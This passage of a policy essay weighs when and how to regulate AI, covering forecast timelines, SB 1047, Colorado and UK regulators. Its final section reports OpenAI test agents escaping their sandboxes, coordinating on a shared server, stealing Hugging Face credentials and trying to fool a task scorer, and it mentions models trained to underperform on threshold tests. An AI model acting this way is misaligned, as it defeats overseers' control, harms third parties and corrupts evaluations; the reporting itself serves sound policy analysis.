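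Other forecasters have also erred in both directions. Respondents to a survey about 2025 overestimated the year-end score on SWE-bench Verified (they expected 88%, and it was 81%) but underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Some events came sooner than Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 predicted. *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of the later scenario, notes that he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to limit chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022.

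Claims that AI would match or replace people by a certain year have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, had settled five prominent forecasts by September 2026 and counted four as misses. The misses include predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one correct forecast was of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *2025 in AI predictions* likewise marks as false a forecast that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025, and as mostly false Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any single human by then.

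These lists favour attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably less accurate than average, and five settled cases are very few. Still, people have tended to predict the replacement of human workers too early, and have sometimes predicted narrower technical achievements too late. A legislator worried about jobs therefore has some reason to discount the earliest dates. There is less reason to do so for cyberattacks or automated AI research, where the latest surprise was that progress came faster than the forecasters expected.

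### Turning a forecast into a starting date

The basic calculation is a subtraction:

latest starting date = date of the capability − lead time

The lead time runs from a bill's introduction to the day its duties can be enforced, and it can vary by years. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, took about 12 months, from January 2025 to January 2026. The EU AI Act took about 63 months, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

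| Forecast | Date of the capability | Latest start with a 12-month lead time | Latest start with a 63-month lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, at the end of the year that the AI Futures Project expects | End of 2027 | End of 2026 | September 2022 |
| Automated coder, Kokotajlo's April median | Mid-2028 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2023 |
| Automated coder, Lifland's April median | Mid-2030 | Mid-2029 | Spring 2025 |
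| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute panel | Mid-2050 | Mid-2049 | Spring 2045 |

The two lead times differ by 51 months, more than twice the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians, so the speed of the legislature matters more than which of the two forecasters is right. A European legislator who wanted rules in force by mid-2028 would have had to propose them in spring 2023, just after GPT-4 came out and before the agents to be regulated existed.

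Twelve months also understates California's lead time. SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and much of the political groundwork dates from then. The lead time is about 23 months if counted from the earlier bill's introduction in February 2024. Legislators would then have to start in summer 2026 to prepare for a capability expected in mid-2028. The European figure of 63 months overstates the time needed, because part of it was a transition period that legislators chose to grant and could have shortened.

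Some forecasts leave no time to pass a statute. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, who sees a "reasonable chance" that AI will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government within six months. The article treats this as an outlier, even among people who worry about such risks. If he is right, a bill with a 12-month lead time would come too late, and governments would have to rely on emergency powers, existing law or the companies' own restraint.

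The deadline for introducing a law also depends on the stage it covers. Suppose a dangerous ability appears in a model in mid-2028, after four months of training, and the company releases the model three months later. With a 12-month lead time, legislators could introduce a rule on release as late as autumn 2027, but they would need to introduce one on internal use by mid-2027 and one on the training run by about March 2027. These differences of a few months can decide whether a fast legislature acts in time, but they hardly matter for a slow one that is years late for every stage.

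The AI Futures dates are earlier than is likely because, since August, the group has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, with no intervention to slow it. Companies did pause some training in 2026, and governments may yet force them to. Legislators should therefore read the dates as forecasts of what happens if nobody acts. A rule that restrains training could delay the capability and give legislators more time, while a rule that governs only products would leave the date roughly unchanged.

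### Why the early tail matters more than the median

If legislators set their start date by subtracting the lead time from the median forecast, the law has an even chance of arriving too late. That is sensible only if a late law does about as much harm as an early one, and for many risks a late law does more. A premature reporting rule creates some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a late rule on securing model weights may come after a foreign intelligence service has already copied them, which cannot be undone.

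A simple version of the problem has an exact solution. Suppose that each month in which the rule applies before anyone needs it costs E, and each month in which the danger exists without the rule costs L. The expected total cost is lowest if the duties start on the date by which the capability has this probability of having arrived:

probability = E / (E + L)

If L equals E, the answer is 50%, the median arrival date. If a month of lateness is nine times as bad as a month of earliness, the rule should be in force by the date when there is a 10% chance that the capability has already appeared. The table applies the formula to an invented forecast with a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, 25% by the end of 2028 and 50% by mid-2030, using a 12-month lead time.

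| Cost of a month's lateness, relative to a month's earliness | Probability to aim for | Duties in force by | Bill introduced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | Mid-2030 | Mid-2029 |
| 3 times as much | 25% | End of 2028 | End of 2027 |
| 9 times as much | 10% | End of 2027 | End of 2026 |

The date in the last row depends only on the early part of the forecast. If the forecaster moved the median from 2030 to 2040 but still saw a 10% chance by the end of 2027, a legislator who thought acting late was nine times as bad as acting early would keep the same date. A late median, such as the Forecasting Research Institute panel's, is therefore not enough to decide when to act. A legislator would also need to know how much probability the panel puts on the next few years.

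Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at only about 6%. By the formula, a legislator who accepted this estimate and considered legislating too late 16 times as bad as legislating too early should still have had rules in force by then, despite a roughly 94% chance that they would be premature.

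The formula assumes that the harm from legislating too early or too late grows steadily each month, and nobody has measured either harm. It is mainly useful for getting legislators to state what they believe about both. When an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, the bank can usually refund it, and a regulator who acts a year late can still fix the problem for future customers, so the median forecast is a reasonable guide for rules on such errors. Theft of a model's weights, or an agent's escape from its developer's control, may be impossible to reverse, and both can happen before release. The chance that dangerous capability arrives early is therefore a stronger reason to start regulating development early than it is for most rules on deployment.

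Legislating for the early tail of the forecasts also has a limit. thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, but also if it collapses when nothing dramatic happens in 2027. A law aimed at the early tail will probably come into force before the danger arrives, so it has to remain tolerable and politically defensible during years when critics can point out that nothing has happened.

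### The cost of acting early and the cost of waiting

David Collingridge argued in 1980 that society can easily change the course of a technology while it is new, but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe is a version of this Collingridge dilemma for AI.

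Leicht's *A Moving Target* uses the EU AI Act to illustrate the danger of legislating early. EU lawmakers first wrote rules for particular uses of AI. When powerful general-purpose models appeared, they added a threshold based on training computation and duties that apply before deployment. Developers then began to get much of their improvement from computation used while a model is running, and to release models in frequent small steps, so the new provisions needed adjusting too. Leicht thinks California's vetoed 2024 bill would have had similar trouble. He thinks no one yet knows whether comprehensive rules should apply to models, to systems or to the companies that build them, and he fears that a wrong choice would become a lasting obstacle and use up political support.

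Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, responds to the same uncertainty by advising policymakers to gather evidence before they write prescriptive rules. Its paper *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* favours testbeds and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. Its research agenda lists 12 main questions and 45 narrower ones about what agents can do, what effects they have and which interventions work.

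Even Leicht doubts that the evidence will come gradually, which makes waiting riskier. A new training method can raise capabilities suddenly, and a small gain can be enough to make a model useful for attacks or for AI research. Legislators who wait for effects on jobs, growth or crime may recognize an important development too late to prepare for it. He therefore opposes a ban on state AI laws and supports early rules on transparency, whistleblowers and outside testing, which would make sense under almost any technical approach. His objection to comprehensive regulation applies much less to a modest first step.

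The proposal to study first has a different weakness for development. A sandbox can show how an agent behaves in a bank, because the bank and its supervisor can watch it work. But finding out whether agents are speeding up research inside an AI company requires the company's own records. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to form a view, and the company decided how much of the evidence the public would see. A legal duty to report would disclose such information at least to the regulator, which waiting would not do. On this question, a light law would therefore be a way to collect the evidence that its opponents want to see before legislating.

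SIPRI, an international security research institute, argues that society has only a short time to shape how AI agents interact with one another. It warns that adding safety measures once a technology is widespread is often costly and cumbersome. Its main example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when interacting trading algorithms helped cause a 15-minute fall in the American stock market that SIPRI estimates cost about $1 trillion. SIPRI does not estimate what retrofitting agents would cost, so its argument supports acting early but gives little guidance on when to start. The argument also supports early action on deployment, since agents from different companies mostly interact after release and no single developer's tests would reveal how they behave together.

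Of the two problems in Collingridge's dilemma, ignorance is the greater one for rules on development, because training methods change within months and outsiders see little of them. Rules on deployment are more likely to be hindered by entrenchment, since thousands of firms may build their operations around agents before a regulator decides what those agents may do. A mistaken rule on training would affect a handful of companies and be comparatively easy to repeal, although it could hold back the whole industry's work while it lasted.

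### Fixed dates, measured triggers and staged powers

Legislators have at least three ways to write a law without knowing when the capability will arrive. They can set a date for the duties to begin. They can pass the law now but have its duties apply only once a test shows a model has a certain ability, which Leicht calls if-then regulation. Or they can impose light duties, such as reporting, now and give a regulator the power to tighten them later. The table compares these designs when legislators expect a capability in mid-2028 but it arrives half a year early or two and a half years late.

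| Design | Capability arrives at the end of 2027 | Capability arrives at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties begin in mid-2028 | Six months without a rule | Two and a half years of duties that nobody yet needs |
| Law in force in mid-2027, with a measured trigger | Duties begin once a test detects the capability | Duties stay dormant until then |
| Reporting from mid-2027, with a power to tighten | Reports may give warning, and the regulator can act | Reporting continues at low cost, and the regulator can hold back |

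A fixed start date is the easiest option to understand and enforce, because companies know when to be ready and have little room to dispute whether the law applies. But if the forecast behind it is wrong, the date is wrong by the same amount. That is tolerable for rules on deployment, because products reach the market gradually and legislators can postpone or amend a rule as they gain experience. For rules on training, legislators have to choose the date before the model exists and with little information from inside the company, so fixed dates tend to lead cautious legislatures to regulate release and use instead.

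A law triggered by a measured level of capability does not depend on forecasting the date accurately, but the measurement must be accurate. Leicht expects most triggers to fail in one of two ways. If the trigger is vague, such as the judgment of an expert panel, companies cannot be sure whether the law applies. If it is precise, a developer can manipulate the result by training its model to score just below the threshold or to perform worse than it can. He adds that politicians gain little credit for passing a law that has no immediate effect.

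Even a numerical trigger can be hard to apply, as Anthropic's safety policy shows. One of the policy's thresholds is met when capabilities are improving, or are likely to improve, at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. In November 2026 the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compared the policy's wording with METR's public report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. If a statute used the same test, a company and its regulator could disagree for months about whether the company's duties had begun, while its models were improving quickly.

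A capability trigger also makes the law regulate development, whether or not legislators intend it. If the duties are supposed to apply before release, someone has to test the model before release. A statute that required safeguards only for released agents with a certain hacking ability would still have to require tests of unreleased ones, give testers access and penalize hiding results.

Staged powers rely less on both the forecast and the test. Their main advantage is that they split the lead time in two. Suppose a reporting law takes 12 months to pass, and the regulator can then impose a stricter duty within three months. Legislators would have to introduce the reporting law 15 months before agents reach dangerous capability, but the regulator could wait until three months before that point to decide whether to impose the stricter duty. If agents' time horizon doubles every four months,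 it would grow eightfold in the year between those two decisions, and the regulator would be judging models much closer to the dangerous one.

This design makes it easier to begin with development. The first stage can require companies to report on training, security incidents and internal use, which the public knows least about, without telling them how to build their models. Reporting is also the duty that burdens companies least. The reports can then help the regulator decide whether the next step should be testing before internal use, tighter security or limits on what deployed agents may do.

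Leicht warns that a legislator who describes AI as an enormous danger but proposes only paperwork will struggle to recruit allies. Giving a regulator the power to tighten the rules partly addresses this problem, since the law then includes a visible response to serious danger. But this power attracts more opposition than a reporting duty alone, because companies risk facing stricter rules at short notice and legislators have to trust the regulator with decisions they might prefer to make themselves. If legislators refuse to delegate, each stricter duty needs a new bill, with a new lead time of 12 months or more.

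## California's vetoed 2024 bill and the case for regulating use

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed duties on developers even before they started training a frontier model. It would also have let a state agency revise which models the bill covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, mainly because it did not consider where people use a model. Many critics of AI regulation share that objection and want the law to govern what people do with AI rather than how models are built.

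### What the bill required, stage by stage

State senator Scott Wiener's bill dates from 7 February 2024, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations if that computation cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, the state agency would have reset the computation thresholds every year. The dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

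The bill's main duties all concerned "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from what is in effect a dangerous agent, a model acting with little human oversight whose conduct would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

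| Stage | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the model against theft and misuse; be able to shut it down promptly; adopt a safety plan and publish it with redactions |
| Before internal use or release | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm; keep test records that outsiders could repeat; take reasonable care over safeguards and over making the model's actions traceable |
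| At internal use or release | Hold the model back if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable; otherwise send the state's Attorney General a signed compliance statement within 30 days |
| Afterwards | Report safety incidents within 72 hours; hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 |

The bill would have required the safety plan to describe the developer's tests and the conditions under which the developer would order a shutdown. A shutdown meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. Owners of large data centres would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

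The bill covered internal use because its second set of duties applied before any use "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model. Anthropic's staff, for example, began working with Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. If that model exceeded the thresholds, SB 1047 would have required a safety plan before pre-training, a risk assessment by 24 February and a statement to the Attorney General by 26 March.

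The bill would not have required developers to get a licence. Each developer would have judged its own risks, and the Attorney General could have sued if it failed to take reasonable care. Courts would have considered, among other things, how its safety plan compared with those of other developers. For a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. If that computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million, much less than the $500 million of damage that counted as critical harm. But the Attorney General could also have sought damages or a court order, and could have acted on an imminent threat before anyone was hurt.

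These penalties and the audits would have started on 1 January 2026. SB 53, the lighter law that succeeded the bill, took effect that month. The veto therefore delayed enforcement very little, but it removed the duty to hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

### Newsom's reasons

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher with her own start-up, thought it would harm American innovation. ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* reported that Newsom had said before the veto that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry".

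Newsom's central complaint in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was that the bill did not consider whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. It applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. For instance, the bill would have covered a large model that summarises restaurant reviews but not a small one that decides which patients to see first. He also thought a law about only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

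The complaint about basic functions is weak when applied to the harms SB 1047 addressed. A developer would have written one safety plan per model, no matter how many customers used the model to summarise reviews. A customer who wants summaries uses the same weights as one who wants help with a nerve agent, so one customer's harmless purpose does not make the model safe.

The point about small models is stronger. The state agency could have lowered the computation threshold but not the $100 million floor, so the law would not have covered a cheaper model, however capable. Bengio and colleagues show how cheaply ability can spread with the case of a small model trained on a larger one's outputs for about $10,000. But this flaw is a reason to cover more models, perhaps with a capability threshold, rather than to stop regulating models.

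Newsom also objected that the bill did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. METR had not yet published its series of time horizons, which now provides such an analysis. A legislature that waited for it would have learned more about how fast AI capabilities are advancing, but still not the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

Newsom's position only partly supports the case for regulating use. Fortune reported that he wanted a future bill to deal solely with AI in high-risk settings, but he made no such demand in his veto message. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only law might be justified.

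### Whether danger lies in the model or in its setting

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a more general case earlier in 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. In one of their examples, a phishing email tells an employee that a deadline is near and asks her to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email never receives. To be sure of refusing such requests, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails. Likewise, most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask about is general laboratory work. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences should operate where attacks arrive, as email scanners and lists of malicious websites already do.

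They say the claim is mainly about misuse, applies less strongly to accidents, and has exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whoever asks for them. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

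*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) gives examples of measures that only a developer can take. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, restrict a system that identifies new pathogens to vetted researchers, or use a model that finds software flaws to fix them before hackers have access to the model. An email provider can do none of this, and the developer must decide on each measure before general release.

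The phishing example is also weaker when applied to agents. A chatbot asked to write one email has little evidence of the email's purpose, but an agent that researches the target, writes the email, takes over the account and copies out the files has the whole attack in its record of the task. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to look for this chain of abilities as an early warning. A developer could train a model to refuse such a task, and could detect the task in its logs. An attacker could still divide the work among several sessions that each looked innocent, so the argument from context keeps some force for agents. It does not apply to the theft of weights, or to an agent that gets out of its training environment, because neither involves a user whose purpose could matter.

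### Foresight, small firms and open weights

Another objection is that a developer cannot know what people will do with a general-purpose model. In a 2025 guide to their views on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions should respond quickly to unforeseeable effects instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". Even experts have missed important abilities. Anderljung and Korinek note that researchers had wide access to GPT-3 for nine months before anyone showed how well it worked to ask the model to think step by step.

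Anderljung and Korinek conclude instead that developers should test models both before and after release. SB 1047 required developers to review their procedures and safeguards every year. It required reasonable care against a short list of catastrophes, which is far less demanding than foreseeing every use. No one downstream is better placed to judge the risks, since a retailer that rents a model cannot inspect it. The objection does show that "reasonable care" is hard to define in a young industry. Under the bill, developers had to consider industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the US AI Safety Institute. But the institute was still developing its guidance on national security risks at the time of the veto, so a company would have had to guess part of what a court might later expect of it.

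The worry about small firms is mostly unfounded, because the bill's thresholds would have exempted a start-up with $5 million to spend on training. Anderljung and Korinek expect rules of this kind to bind only a handful of rich companies, but they accept that the extra burden could make the market for the most advanced systems more concentrated. They propose subsidising computing for smaller players and using antitrust powers. SB 1047 included plans for a public computing cluster.

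Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly, because many build on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The shutdown duty did not rule out such models, since it covered only copies under the developer's control. But the safety plan had to address the risk that others might modify the model to cause harm, and the developer could not publish the weights if that risk was unreasonable. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers stripped the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. As open models grew more capable, their developers would have found it harder to argue that safeguards reduced the risk. At some point the bill would probably have prevented the release of a strong open model, which would have harmed the businesses and researchers who relied on such models.

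Narayanan and Kapoor respond that regulators should ask how much danger a model adds to what existing tools already allow. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in finding software vulnerabilities but substantial risk in making intimate images of people without their consent. The software judgment was about the models of that time, and an open model with the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic limited to selected partners, would need a new assessment.

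Rules on use are also hardest to enforce for open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company that runs its own model can watch for abuse, close accounts and help the police. But nobody can monitor a copy on a criminal's own machines. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes some safeguards on open models as trivial to disable, though still useful against accidents and unsophisticated users. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes a middle course, with stricter conditions for publishing more capable models. Such a rule would not restrict training, but it would regulate the model itself, and it would have to apply before release because no one can recall the weights afterwards.

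### Punishing misuse, and the time that slow adoption allows

Fraud, computer intrusion and the release of pathogens are already crimes, so opponents ask what a law on models would add. Anderljung and Korinek agree that the law should intervene as close to the harm as it can, and they support measures such as having DNA manufacturers screen their orders for dangerous sequences. But punishment comes after the harm, and it is little use after mass casualties. They also doubted in 2024 that the US government could stop a company from deploying a model it knew to be dangerous, because the powers it might have tried to use existed for other purposes.

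Criminal law is also hard to apply to agents. Suppose a sales manager tells an agent to find out a competitor's prices, and the agent breaks into the competitor's server to get them. The manager did not ask for a break-in, the developer did not know of it, and nobody can prosecute software. Many serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, so no one may have committed one. SB 1047 avoided this problem for the largest harms by using the test of whether the conduct would have been a crime if a person had done it.

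Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. SB 1047 would meet the first two criteria but not the third, since an elected legislature passed it. Their objection would apply mainly to its ban on releasing risky models. They describe transparency and auditing, which made up much of the rest of the bill, as common ground with people who fear AI more than they do.

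Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In cybersecurity, that means paying people who report flaws and giving hospitals, schools and power companies AI tools to test their own defences. They point out that free automated programs have outperformed people at finding software flaws for years, and that defenders gained most from them. Controls on models work for only months, because rivals and open models soon catch up. To make controls last, a government would have to license releases and restrict open weights.

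A few months can still be valuable, because defenders can use them to fix flaws that the newest model has found. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that evaluations before release could give defenders this kind of head start. They also concede that American governments have done little to build resilience. A policy that relied on resilience alone would therefore depend on work that is mostly still to be done, and a government can pursue both resilience and evaluations before release. Anderljung and Korinek compare aviation, where a regulator approves new aircraft and other rules govern who may fly them.

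The remaining argument concerns how quickly AI will change industries. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will resemble those of earlier technologies. In slides in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the timescale for its transformative effects as "over decades". Before agents can change an industry, companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. If that takes years, a regulator can watch the early adopters and correct mistakes before most firms have made them. The writer Derek Thompson, who is much more worried than they are about misuse, agrees with them about jobs. American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in occupations that seemed easy to automate.

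This is a good reason to rely on deployment rules for agents in offices, banks and hospitals. It does not apply to criminals because, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, an attacker has no organisation to reform. It also does not apply to AI developers, which adopt their own products faster than anyone else. Anthropic, for example, kept Claude Mythos Preview out of its internal agent tools for only 24 hours. The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* rejects the comparison with earlier technologies but suggests that the policy conclusions may still be right, because a society facing such an unusual technology would be in danger if it slowed down its own defences.

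### What counts as a use when an agent chooses the steps

Regulating use is simplest when a product has one purpose, such as ranking job applicants, but agents often have no fixed purpose. A user might ask an agent to reduce her household bills. It might compare energy prices, cancel an insurance policy, apply for a loan to pay off an expensive credit card, and send her payslips to the lender. A shopping assistant would then be arranging consumer credit, though nobody had decided to use it for that. A law that sorted products into high and low risk by their intended purpose would require the company offering the agent to predict the loan application.

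The problem is smaller if the law attaches duties to actions. A lender must follow credit law whether the application comes from a person or a program, and a bank can demand confirmation of any large payment. DRCF (2026), a joint body of four British regulators, reported that companies it spoke to wanted duties to depend on what a system does and how autonomous it is. One suggestion was that an agent's authority should expire when its task is complete, for example when the user has the mortgage they asked it to find.

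"Use" is therefore a workable category when an agent has to go through a bank, an employer or another business with its own legal duties, but an agent that breaks into a stranger's server doesn't go through any such business.

### Colorado's law on high-risk uses

Colorado tried to regulate AI by its use in 2024. According to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026), a newsletter article, its law required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, assess their systems' effects and protect people from algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May 2026, before the law took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law requires disclosure, gives people a right to have a human review consequential decisions, and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

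Because the first law never operated, it provides no evidence about whether its duties would have protected anyone or how much they would have cost. It does show that a law about uses can be as hard to sustain politically as one about models. Regulating uses has also been slow. At least two years will separate the passage of the 2024 law from the first duties under its replacement, enough time for agents' time horizon to double six times at the recent rate.

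The surviving duties address some harms much better than others. A right to human review gives a remedy to someone whose loan application an agent turns down, but it would not help a company whose network an agent had broken into.

### British regulators and existing law

Britain has relied on existing law. The DRCF brings together the national regulators for competition and consumer protection (CMA), financial services (FCA), data protection (ICO) and communications (Ofcom). In March 2026 they published *The Future of Agentic AI*, a discussion paper that does not set policy. All four agreed that existing law covers agents, and that a company remains responsible for complying with it however autonomous its agent is. They found that most agents in use still needed close supervision and handled only tasks with a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim.

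Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes the paper's example of a large retailer whose autonomous customer assistant could involve all four regulators at once.

| What the assistant does | Regulator | Legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| Decides who gets credit or a loyalty discount | ICO | Automated decisions about people |
| Recommends or arranges a financial product | FCA | Rules on financial services |
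| Gathers and summarises information from other websites | Ofcom | Possible duties as a search service |
| Steers customers away from competitors | CMA | Competition and consumer protection |

This is an advantage of deployment rules. The retailer could not escape them by calling its assistant an agent, and no legislature had to predict when such assistants would arrive, because laws that already cover a harm apply immediately when a new technology causes it.

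The gaps are between the four regulators, none of which sees everything the assistant does, and along the supply chain. One company may supply the model, another the system built on it, and the retailer the instructions. This makes it hard to establish who caused a harmful result, which the DRCF calls the "many hands problem". It recommends that companies map their systems and set clear thresholds at which an agent must ask a person for approval. The firms it consulted added that agents act faster than existing review processes can follow. IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk-based approach to agentic AI* reports that organisations preferred to avoid a new statute for agents but wanted to know how the regulators would coordinate.

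Some harms might also escape notice. In experiments, pricing agents based on language models have settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to. Nobody has yet documented this in a real market. But customers who paid too much would have little reason to suspect it, and a regulator might find no agreement between the sellers.

Digital Watch observes that Britain relies more on enforcement after harm, while the EU tries to prevent some harms before deployment. Of the DRCF's four scenarios, the one with the most acute near-term risk is where companies adopt agents everywhere despite their limited ability, so that small errors reach very large numbers of people. In that scenario, regulators could not count on slow adoption to give them time. Deployment rules could still prevent much of the harm, provided regulators act on early complaints.

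### Which harms deployment rules can reach

Deployment rules work best when an identifiable business stands between the agent and the person it might hurt, someone notices the harm, and money or a corrected decision can repair it.

| Harm | Who could prevent or repair it | What deployment rules can do |
|---|---|---|
| An agent pays the wrong account | The bank | Require confirmation and a refund |
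| An agent wrongly refuses a loan | The lender | Require disclosure and human review |
| Pricing agents keep prices high | The sellers | Penalise it, if anyone detects it |
| A criminal attacks a hospital with a downloaded model | The hospital, through better security | Strengthen the target, but not control the model |
| A thief copies an unreleased model's weights | The developer | Nothing before the theft |
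| An agent breaks out of a training or test environment | The developer | Nothing before the escape |

The first two harms probably make up most of what agents will do wrong in ordinary commerce. A law like SB 1047 would have added almost no protection against them, because a mistaken payment falls far short of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Newsom's preference for considering the setting in which AI is used is right for these harms.

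Theft of a model's weights and escape by the model itself happen on the developer's own premises. SB 1047 would have required developers to have security against theft in place before training began, and to report any escape or theft within 72 hours. A law covering only products and their users would not have applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026.

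## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 and the case for rules before release

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its production systems, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the attack, so a rule on release would never have applied to that model.

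Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report reconstructing the event and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher wrote the METR report after six days on OpenAI's premises.

### The warnings and the attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. It had switched off the filters that block such work in its products to measure the most the models could do before designing safeguards. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access. But the sandboxes shared an internal server that supplied software packages, and agents had been misusing that server since the spring.

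| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | In a training run, an agent with a task it cannot finish offline tries to reach the internet through the server and fails |
| 26 May | Agents get through; around this time an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet use and an agent exchanging messages with others |
| 26–27 June | During an ExploitGym run, agents gain administrator access to the server; an alarm goes off, and on-call staff let the run continue |
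| 4–7 July | The server fails under the agents' traffic; OpenAI rebuilds it, blocks the routes it knows about and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to its own agents; it stops the test and informs Hugging Face |
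| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its part |

OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The most telling sign was the June alarm, two weeks before the attack began. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop. When testing resumed on 7 July, the managers responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant.

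OpenAI also needed help to recognise its own agents' work. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with the break-in, and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

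METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports gave a different motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report still describes them as hunting for solutions online. According to METR, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret string that counts as the answer to each task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject an answer obtained by the wrong method. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer never checked the method, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

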